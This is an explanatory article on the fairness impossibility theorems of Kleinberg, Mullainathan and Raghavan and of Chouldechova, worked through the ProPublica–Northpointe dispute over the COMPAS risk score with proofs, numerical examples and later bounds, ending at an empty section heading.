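# Why Calibration and Equal Error Rates Conflict: The Fairness Impossibility Theorems of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and of Chouldechova

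## What was the dispute over COMPAS about?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a new arrest or an unpaid loan. The fairness impossibility theorems show that, except in special cases, when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score must fail at least one of several reasonable tests of fairness between the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved one such theorem in 2016, and Chouldechova proved another in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

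The theorems became well known because they explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS analysed the same data and rejected the charge.

### COMPAS and its scores

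COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998. The software combines a person's criminal record with answers to a long questionnaire. Northpointe has published which variables each scale uses but keeps their weights secret. The two main risk scales cover any new offence and new violent offences, and the dispute was mostly about the first.

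Agencies use the scores at several stages of a case. Broward County in Florida, where the disputed data come from, uses them mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Michigan includes them in the report that a judge receives before sentencing, and its Department of Corrections has a manual on this use, *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). COMPAS is still in use. According to Severson's draft study of a New Mexico jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), hundreds of American jurisdictions have adopted it. Staff at that jail use it within 72 hours of admission to decide how securely to house each inmate.

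Each COMPAS risk scale runs from 1 to 10, and the numbers are ranks, according to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The company orders a reference population of offenders, called the norm group, by raw score and divides the list into ten roughly equal parts, numbered from lowest to highest. A defendant's score is the number of the part his raw score would fall into. A score of 4 therefore means that about 30% of the norm group rank as less risky than he does and about 60% as more risky. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

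A score of 4 does not mean a 40% chance of a new arrest, or any other particular chance. Northpointe warns in the guide that if the norm group consisted of very violent people, a low score for violence could still go with a considerable risk of violence.

### How to measure fairness

Most of the measures in the dispute come from a two-by-two table. An analyst picks a threshold, labels everyone who scores above it high-risk and everyone else low-risk, and then counts how many people with each label did and did not have the outcome.

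| | Labelled low-risk | Labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have the outcome (negative class) | true negatives (TN) | false positives (FP) |
| Has the outcome (positive class) | false negatives (FN) | true positives (TP) |

In the COMPAS data, the positive class is the people with a new arrest. We can calculate four fractions from the table.

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the whole group that has the outcome: (FN + TP) / (TN + FP + FN + TP).
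- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the negative class labelled high-risk: FP / (TN + FP).
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of the positive class labelled low-risk: FN / (FN + TP).
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who turn out to have the outcome: TP / (FP + TP).

Much of the dispute comes from the choice of denominator, because the two error rates divide by a row total, whereas PPV divides by a column total.

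A fairness criterion requires a quantity like these to be equal in two groups. *Error rate balance*, also known as equalized odds, means that both groups have the same FPR and the same FNR at a given threshold. *Predictive parity* means that they have the same PPV at a given threshold. *Statistical parity* means that the same share of each group gets the high-risk label. Statistical parity played little part in the dispute, and Chouldechova considers it hard to justify when the task is to predict reoffending.

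Other criteria apply to the score itself, before anyone picks a threshold. *Sufficiency* holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. *Calibration within groups* also requires that frequency to match the score, so in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v have the outcome. If 40% of the people who score 0.3 in each group have the outcome, the score is sufficient at that value but not calibrated, since calibration would require 30%. (Chouldechova uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency.) Error rate balance also has a version that does not need a threshold. *Balance for the positive class* means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* means the same for people who do not.

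A COMPAS score is a rank from 1 to 10, not a probability, so there is no predicted arrest rate to compare with the actual one. An analyst can therefore test COMPAS for sufficiency, but not for calibration in the strict sense. If the score is sufficient, the analyst can make it calibrated within groups by replacing each number with the share of people at that number who have a new arrest.

Chouldechova points out that sufficiency does not guarantee predictive parity, because the high-risk label covers several scores. If one group's high-risk members mostly score 9 or 10 and the other's mostly score 5 or 6, the groups' PPVs will differ even when each score corresponds to the same reoffense rate in both groups.

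### What ProPublica found

Angwin and colleagues began with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and tried to ride off on them with a friend. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the case for bias has to rest on the statistics.

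Those appear in a companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to public criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They counted someone as a reoffender if that person was arrested again within two years, a period taken from Northpointe's guide, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. After removing people they believed they could not follow for long enough, they had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

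ProPublica counted every score of 5 or more as high-risk, which merges Northpointe's medium and high bands. The reporters did this because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low-risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled high-risk | 805 | 349 |
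| New arrest, labelled low-risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled high-risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been labelled low-risk. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants, and Angwin and colleagues reported this disparity as bias. The last line of the table also comes from ProPublica, which reported that the score "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate in both groups.

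The reporters also ran a regression to see whether other differences between the groups explained the gap in scores. Holding age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending fixed, they found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. Because the regression holds later reoffending fixed, it compares people within the same row of the table, and so it measures much the same disparity as the error rates.

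Three years later, the economist Barenstein plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date and found a mistake in ProPublica's data (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). The records ended on 1 April 2016, so ProPublica should have dropped everyone screened after 1 April 2014, because they had less than two years of follow-up. It dropped only those with no new arrest, which left 998 reoffenders screened after the cutoff in the sample.

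The mistake inflated the base rates. With those people removed, the base rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change (28% and 49%), since the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the rest. PPV falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. If anything, the correction weakens the other side's case, because the gap in PPV grows from about four percentage points to six.

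### The replies

Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, first objected to the reporters' method. In their 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they stressed that they were not advocating for COMPAS. They argued that the reporters had ignored the accepted standards psychologists and educational testers already have for deciding whether a test is biased. Under those standards, bias depends on whether the test predicts equally well, and whether a given score predicts the same thing, in each group. A difference in average scores is not evidence of bias.

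They reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. To test whether COMPAS predicts reoffending equally well for both groups, they computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. They found 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

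This result does little to rebut ProPublica's criticism, because each AUC only measures how well COMPAS ranks defendants within one racial group. If COMPAS added two points to every Black defendant's score, and no score hit the top of the scale, the ranking of Black defendants and their AUC would stay the same. Their false positive rate would rise sharply.

The second test is more to the point. Flores and colleagues compared how often defendants in each of Northpointe's bands had a new arrest:

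| COMPAS band | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 29% | 35% |
| Medium (5–7) | 53% | 56% |
| High (8–10) | 73% | 75% |

They then used regressions to predict new arrests. When the model controlled only for age and sex, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adding the COMPAS score to the model reduced the ratio to 1.09, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the COMPAS scale also raised the odds by a similar amount in both groups. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race.

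That is approximately the claim of sufficiency, and it holds up fairly well. The six-point gap in the low band is not trivial, but some of it may come from grouping scores together, since white defendants cluster towards the bottom of the scale. Chouldechova compared the groups at each of the ten scores and also found approximate agreement. The violence scale seems to fit the claim less well. In its high band, Flores and colleagues found that 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, though again the effect of race was not significant once they took the score into account.

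They also objected that the recidivism scales were not meant for defendants awaiting trial. The guide partly supports this, since its example for pretrial services is a different scale, which measures the risk of failing to appear in court. But Broward County did use the recidivism scales on such defendants, and if they are the wrong population for a test of bias, that counts equally against a finding of no bias. Their other objection was that ProPublica reduced a three-band score to two bands and wrongly grouped medium scores with high ones. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high-risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, a wider relative gap than when medium scores were included. Chouldechova found imbalance in both error rates across the range of thresholds.

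Northpointe responded with a technical report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, also from 2016. The company's summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, argues mainly that the reporters relied on statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, and that the evidence of bias disappears when the correct statistics are used. For Northpointe, the correct statistics were the share of people labelled high-risk who had no new arrest and the share of people labelled low-risk who did. By ProPublica's counts, 35% of Black defendants labelled low-risk had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with that label, so a low score was, if anything, slightly too generous to Black defendants.

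ProPublica and Northpointe measured the same errors against different totals. COMPAS labelled 805 Black defendants high-risk who then had no new arrest. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest and got 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants labelled high-risk, which gives 37%. For white defendants, 349 were labelled high-risk and had no new arrest, which is 23% by ProPublica's measure and 41% by Northpointe's. The error rate was therefore much higher for Black defendants by ProPublica's measure and slightly higher for white defendants by Northpointe's.

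Each side had correctly measured a different quantity and treated it as the test of fairness. Nobody in the exchange had settled whether Northpointe could have built a score that passed both tests, given that 51% of one group and 39% of the other were arrested again.

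## Why can the criteria not all hold when base rates differ?

Northpointe could not have built a score that equalized positive predictive value (PPV) and both error rates across groups with different base rates. If a high-risk label has the same PPV in two such groups, then the false positive rate, the false negative rate or both must differ between them, except in degenerate cases such as a label that produces no false positives. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and does not depend on race, crime or the method used to compute the score.

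### A worked example

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and everyone gets a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. The score is calibrated within groups, so in each group 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome, as do 20% of the people who score 0.2. The groups differ only in how many people get each score, with 500 people scoring 0.8 in A and 200 in B. Everyone who scores 0.8 gets the high-risk label.

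| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, has the outcome (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Score 0.8, does not (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Score 0.2, has the outcome (FN) | 100 | 160 |
| Score 0.2, does not (TN) | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 5.9% |
| FNR | 20% | 50% |
| Average score in the positive class | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score in the negative class | 0.32 | 0.235 |

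This score is unbiased by Northpointe's measure, because high-risk and low-risk labels are each wrong one time in five in both groups. But it is badly biased against A by ProPublica's measure, because people in A who do not have the outcome are more than three times as likely as those in B to be labeled high-risk.

A has a higher false positive rate than B partly because it has more high-risk labels. If one in five of those labels is wrong in each group, A has 100 false positives and B has 40. A also has fewer people without the outcome (500 against 680), so its false positives are divided by a smaller number, which widens the gap. B has the higher false negative rate because it has more low-risk labels, and therefore more missed cases, and fewer people with the outcome to divide them by.

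To try to repair this, an analyst could raise B's FPR to 20% by moving 120 of the people in B who score 0.2 into the high-risk category, which would add 96 false positives and 24 true positives. B's PPV would then drop from 80% to 57.5%, and its FNR would still be 42.5%, about twice A's.

### A proof for labels

Chouldechova shows that no other relabelling would do better, using an equation that links the base rate, PPV and the two error rates. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not.

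1. Among the pN people with the outcome, a share 1 − FNR have the high-risk label. The number of true positives is therefore TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
2. PPV is TP / (TP + FP), so the number of false positives for each true positive is (1 − PPV)/PPV. At a PPV of 80% there is one false positive for every four true positives. This gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The FPR is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Substituting the first two results, N cancels and leaves

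FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. The equation rearranges the table of counts, so it holds for any group and any way of assigning labels that produces at least one true positive. In the example, it gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for B.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are equal. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, and the FPRs must differ in the same proportion as the odds. If B kept its PPV of 80% and matched A's FNR of 20%, its FPR would be 9.4%, less than half of A's. B could not reach A's FPR of 20% at that PPV, because its FPR would be only 11.8% even if everyone in B who has the outcome had the high-risk label.

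### The error rates of COMPAS

The same equation splits the gap that ProPublica found into three parts. The table below shows the results for each group, calculated from ProPublica's counts, and the ratio of each figure for Black defendants to the figure for white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
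| False positives per true positive, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| Share of reoffenders labelled high-risk, 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| FPR (the product of the three) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

The base rates contribute a factor of 1.63, so even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the FPR would have been 63% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The small difference in PPV that ProPublica reported reduces this gap, and the difference in FNR increases it. With Barenstein's corrected base rates, the base-rate factor rises to about 1.8 and the PPV factor falls to about 0.8.

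These factors break the gap down arithmetically, but they do not show that the base rates caused any particular share of it. Northpointe could not control the base rates, but it could in principle have made trade-offs among the other quantities. For example, it could have given both groups the same PPV and the same FPR by missing many more Black reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that the FNR for Black defendants would have had to rise from 28% to around 70%.

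The equation alone therefore does not explain why both of COMPAS's error rates disadvantaged Black defendants. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) gave the reason in a *Washington Post* article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They found the conflict between the two sides' criteria independently, at about the same time as Chouldechova, but from the stronger assumption that the two groups reoffend at the same rate within each risk category, low as well as high.

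On that assumption, a group can have a higher base rate only if a larger share of its members is in the high-risk category. In the example, A has a larger high-risk share than B, which raises A's FPR and lowers its FNR. In the roughly 5,000 cases that Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined, COMPAS rated 58% of Black defendants medium or high risk, against 33% of white defendants. The assumption is only approximately true of COMPAS, but the gap in base rates is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

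Error rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. Applying a single threshold to everyone produced a higher FPR in that group. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, and the base rate is only the average risk.

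### A proof for scores

Chouldechova's proof concerns labels, so it applies only once someone has picked a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about the scores themselves.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person has a set of recorded features, and whoever assigns the scores cannot distinguish between people with identical features. A known fraction of the people with each set of features have the outcome being predicted. A *risk assignment* sorts people into bins by their features, sometimes splitting people with the same features at random, and gives everyone in a bin the same score between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions: (A) calibration within groups, (B) balance for the negative class and (C) balance for the positive class.

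Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove in Theorem 1.1 that a risk assignment can satisfy all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. Perfect prediction means that, for every set of features, either everyone with those features has the outcome or nobody does.

In the proof, each group has N people, of whom μ have the outcome, so its base rate is μ/N. The average score is x in the negative class and y in the positive class. Conditions (B) and (C) require x and y to be the same in both groups, but N and μ may differ.

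First, calibration fixes each group's total score. If n people in a group have score v, their scores add up to vn and, by calibration, vn of them have the outcome. Adding these up over all the scores shows that the group's total score equals μ, the number of its members who have the outcome. In the example, A's scores add up to 500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 500, and B's to 200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2 = 320. These are the sizes of the two positive classes.

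**Step 2: the total splits by class.** The N − μ people without the outcome have an average score of x, and the μ people with it have an average of y. Between them they account for the whole total, so

(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

**Step 3: each group gives a line.** Moving μy to the right and dividing by N − μ turns the equation into

x = μ/(N − μ) × (1 − y).

For given N and μ, this is a straight line in x and y whose slope depends only on the group's odds of the outcome. In the example, A's line is x = 1 − y and B's is x = 0.47 × (1 − y). Each group's averages lie on its line, since 0.32 = 1 − 0.68 for A and 0.235 = 0.47 × (1 − 0.50) for B.

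**Step 4.** Balance requires a single pair of values, x and y, that lies on both lines. Every such line passes through x = 0, y = 1. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and any point on them meets this requirement. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at x = 0, y = 1.

At that point the average score of the negative class is 0. No score is below 0, so everyone in that class must score exactly 0. Similarly, everyone in the positive class must score exactly 1. The scores then predict every outcome perfectly, and because they depend only on the features, the features must determine the outcome.

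The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to probabilities that a judge or a doctor estimates by hand. Adding group membership as a feature does not remove the conflict, because the proof already covers that case. The reason the base rates differ does not matter either. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any method of estimating a person's chance of being a carrier must produce skewed estimates for at least one sex, or give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other, or do the same for carriers.

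### How the two theorems differ

Neither theorem is a special case of the other. When the predictions are high-risk or low-risk labels, Chouldechova's theorem needs a weaker assumption. It assumes equal PPV, which concerns only the people labelled high-risk, so people labelled low-risk may have the outcome more often in one group than in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem also covers labels if each label's score is the share of people with that label who have the outcome. Calibration within groups then requires people with the same label to have the outcome equally often in both groups.

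Her theorem does not show that calibration and equal error rates conflict for scores with many values, because a calibrated score can have different PPVs in the two groups. Suppose that A's scores stay the same, but B now has 392 people who score 0.653, of whom 256 have the outcome, and 608 who score 0.105, of whom 64 do. B's base rate is still 32%, and the score is still calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups now have an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 20%.

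This example shows that a calibrated score can have equal error rates across groups at one threshold, so the theorems are often summarised slightly too strongly as saying that calibration and equal error rates cannot coexist. The PPV still differs, at 65% in B and 80% in A, as Chouldechova's equation requires. The balance conditions also fail, since people with the outcome have an average score of 0.54 in B and 0.68 in A. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome and also among people without it, so the error rates cannot be equal at every threshold.

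COMPAS scores are ranks, so strict calibration does not apply to them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a version of the impossibility theorem that requires only sufficiency instead of calibration. If base rates differ, a sufficient score with equal error rates at every threshold must predict the outcome perfectly. Recalibrating such a score preserves both balance conditions, so the argument about the two lines applies to the recalibrated score.

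They also bring in statistical parity, and show that it conflicts with each of the other two criteria when base rates differ:

- *Statistical parity and sufficiency* can never hold together. If both groups had the same mix of scores, and each score went with the same frequency of the outcome, the groups would have the same base rate.
- *Statistical parity and equal error rates* can hold together only if the score carries no information about the outcome. The share of a group labelled high-risk is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates and different values of p, these shares are equal only when 1 − FNR = FPR, which means that people with and without the outcome are equally likely to get the label.

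Kleinberg and colleagues had already pointed out both conflicts, but without noting the exception to the second. Giving everyone the same score satisfies statistical parity and both balance conditions, whatever the base rates are. Such a score is useless, so the exception has little practical importance.

### Earlier results in educational testing

Researchers studying educational and employment tests ran into similar conflicts around 1970. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace this work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether standardised tests discriminated against Black applicants.

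The psychologist Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if predictions from a common regression line are consistently too low for its members. Flores and colleagues later applied a similar standard to COMPAS. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test that met Cleary's standard could still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. The calibrated score in the worked example fails his criterion. If the outcome were success in a job, 500 people in A and 320 in B would succeed if hired. Employers who hired everyone with a score of 0.8 would hire 500 people from A but only 200 from B.

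Richard Darlington showed in the same year that the two proposals conflict by expressing each as a requirement on the correlation between group membership and test score. Let c be the correlation between group and outcome, and r the correlation between score and outcome. Cleary's criterion requires the correlation between group and score to be c/r, and Thorndike's requires it to be c. Darlington added a third criterion, similar to error rate balance, that group membership should have no direct effect on the score once the outcome is fixed. This requires a correlation of c × r. If c is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the three criteria require correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

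The three values agree only if r = 1, meaning the test predicts perfectly, or if c = 0, meaning the outcome is unrelated to the group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington's result is narrower than theirs. It concerns correlations, and Hutchinson and Mitchell believe his versions of Cleary's criterion and of the third criterion are valid only when group, score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, whereas Theorem 1.1 assumes no particular distribution.

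Testing researchers also defined the criteria in Chouldechova's theorem. Robert Linn described equal PPV in 1973 without advocating it, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal error rates for both classes in 1976. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards.

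## When does the conflict disappear, and how large is it otherwise?

For yes-or-no outcomes, the conflict disappears only when the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect (Theorem 1.1). Otherwise some violation remains, and its net size depends on how inaccurate the score is and how unevenly the two groups are spread across the outcome classes.

### Repairs that fail

Several obvious repairs fail because Kleinberg and colleagues already allow for them in their model.

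Letting the score depend on group membership, for example through a separate formula for each race, does not avoid the conflict. The model seems to exclude such scores, since it assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to have the outcome whichever group they belong to. But group membership can itself be a feature. An analyst can split any set of features that occurs in both groups into two, one per group, and leave everything else as it was. Theorem 1.1 then applies, because the pair of formulas is a risk assignment like any other.

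Randomising does not help either, because the proof uses only the expected totals in each bin, however people came to be there.

Changing the algorithm does not remove the conflict, since the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. The conflict remains even when the scores are based on exact knowledge of how common the outcome is among people with each set of features, which no real algorithm has. More informative features shrink the conflict by bringing prediction closer to perfect, but they do not remove it.

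The same is true of a human judge. Anything she notices that is missing from the file also counts as a feature, and if she only decides yes or no, Chouldechova's equation applies to her decisions as it does to any other labels.

### The exceptions

If both groups have the same base rate, giving everyone that rate as a score satisfies all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. However, that score cannot distinguish between people, and more informative scores can still fail the conditions. Suppose group C has the same 50% base rate as group A from the worked example, but better data, so that half its members score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Both groups' scores are calibrated, but people with the outcome score 0.82 on average in C and 0.68 in A, so balance fails.

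An analyst could restore balance by making C's scores less accurate. If the analyst swapped the scores of a random eighth of the people at each score, 80% of one half and 20% of the other would have the outcome, as in A. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most accurate calibrated score fails the balance conditions, any score that passes must be less accurate. They also show that if everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether any informative score passes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

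Under perfect prediction, everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. All three conditions then hold whatever the base rates are.

Chouldechova's criteria can also be met at unequal base rates if a label produces no false positives. PPV is then 100%, so the factor (1 − PPV)/PPV in her equation is zero, and the FPR is zero at any base rate and any FNR. Suppose a label picks out exactly half of the people with the outcome in each of groups A and B, and nobody else. It covers 250 people in A and 160 in B. Both groups have a PPV of 100%, an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 50%, although their base rates are 50% and 32%. The label still misses 410 people who have the outcome.

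People labelled low-risk have the outcome more often in A (250 of 750, or 33%) than in B (160 of 840, or 19%). When there are no false positives, the odds of the outcome among people labelled low-risk are p/(1 − p) × FNR. If the FNR is the same in both groups and the base rates differ, these odds can match only when the FNR is zero. Also requiring equal outcome rates among people labelled low-risk therefore makes perfect prediction the only way to meet all the requirements when base rates differ and the high-risk label catches at least one person who has the outcome.

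The conflict can also vanish when the outcome is a quantity, such as income. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a score of 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group and outcome are unrelated. The score is then calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same score, even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictions are imperfect.

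### How large the conflict is

Real base rates are rarely equal and real predictions are never perfect, so the practical question is how close a score can come. Kleinberg and colleagues give a first answer in Theorem 1.2. If a score nearly satisfies all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. More exactly, if each condition holds to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

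f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The square root in f makes the theorem a weak restriction in practice. The base rates in ProPublica's data differ by 12 percentage points, but at any tolerance above about 1.2% they qualify as nearly equal under the theorem, which then rules nothing out.

Elzayn and Goldin replace this bound with an exact equation. They assume that the score is calibrated overall, meaning that a fraction v of all the people with score v have the outcome when the two groups are pooled. It need not be calibrated in each group. For any such score and a yes-or-no outcome,

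weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × gap in group share.

Miscalibration at a given score is the difference between the groups in how often people with that score have the outcome. Imbalance in a class is the difference between the groups' average scores in that class. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population with that score or in that class, multiplied by both groups' shares of those people. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gap in group share is the first group's share of the positive class minus its share of the negative class. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

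In the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.16. Group A contains 500 of the 820 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 500 of the 1,180 without it (42.4%), a gap of 0.186. The budget is 0.16 × 0.186 ≈ 0.030. Because the score is calibrated within groups, all of this must be imbalance. The gap of 0.18 in the positive class, weighted by 0.41 × 0.61 × 0.39, contributes 0.018, and the gap of 0.085 in the negative class contributes the other 0.012.

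The average scores explain why there has to be an imbalance. Calibration makes A's average score exceed B's by 0.18, the gap in base rates. Across both groups, people with the outcome score 0.61 on average and people without it score 0.27. A has more people with the outcome, but that accounts for only 0.18 × 0.34 ≈ 0.06 of the gap. The remaining 0.12 can only come from people in A scoring higher on average than people in B with the same outcome. The weights divide this 0.12 by four, which gives 0.030. With perfect prediction, the two outcome averages would be 1 and 0, and the difference in base rates would account for the whole gap.

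The equation also works for labels if each label's score is the share of all people with that label who have the outcome. The last column below applies it to ProPublica's counts, with scores of 5 or more labeled high-risk and Black defendants as the first group.

| | Groups A and B | COMPAS labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.160 | 0.226 |
| Gap in group share | 0.186 | 0.116 |
| Budget (the product) | 0.0298 | 0.0263 |
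| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0116 |
| Imbalance, positive class | 0.0176 | 0.0062 |
| Imbalance, negative class | 0.0122 | 0.0085 |

The COMPAS labels violate both calibration and equal error rates, and the two violations contribute similar amounts to the equation's total. The gaps in error rates are several times as large as the gaps in outcome rates among people with the same label, but they count for less in the equation because moving from the low-risk to the high-risk label raises a person's score only from 0.32 to 0.62. The equation's weights need not match how much each violation matters to anybody.

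The budget is also a net sum, so violations in opposite directions cancel. Groups A and C have equal base rates, so their budget is zero. Yet people with the outcome score 0.14 higher in C than in A, and people without it score 0.14 lower. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a smaller error means a smaller budget. That is true of the net total, but a more accurate score can still widen a particular gap.

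### Experiments on real data

Elzayn and Goldin checked the equation on ProPublica's data by training their own models to predict new arrests without using race. They used four standard kinds of model and gradually added features to each. As the error fell, the measured total also fell, staying close to the predicted line. Because the equation follows from algebra, this mainly confirms that the models were close enough to calibrated overall for the equation to apply.

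Elzayn and Goldin ran existing fairness methods from two software libraries, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that methods which reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. As an extreme case, giving all 2,000 people in the worked example a score of 0.41 would remove the imbalance but increase the budget from 0.030 to 0.045, all of it miscalibration. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a model only for imbalance in the positive class, the imbalance in the negative class reversed direction on the COMPAS data. On some of the other datasets, both imbalances shrank.

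Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in an earlier study, *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality, and that small tolerances make Chouldechova's three criteria much easier to satisfy together. Her equation supports this. At the base rates in ProPublica's data, it allows PPVs of 65% for Black and 60% for white defendants, FNRs of 50% and 45%, and FPRs of 28.5% and 23.8%, so that no gap exceeds five percentage points.

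Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of whole-percentage rates that satisfy the equation. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. They then searched five real datasets for sets of people who could receive a label without breaking the tolerances, when 30% of the labels were false positives. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates were 40% for rural and 28% for urban pupils, they found such sets whether 5% or 90% of pupils received the label. For the German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, they found none. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, they found such sets only when between 5% and 10% of patients received the label.

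These results show only what is arithmetically possible. The search could use the true outcomes to choose whom to label, whereas a model has to work from features and may find nothing comparable. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set exists, some function picks it out, but that function might simply be a list of the right people.

### Changing the demands

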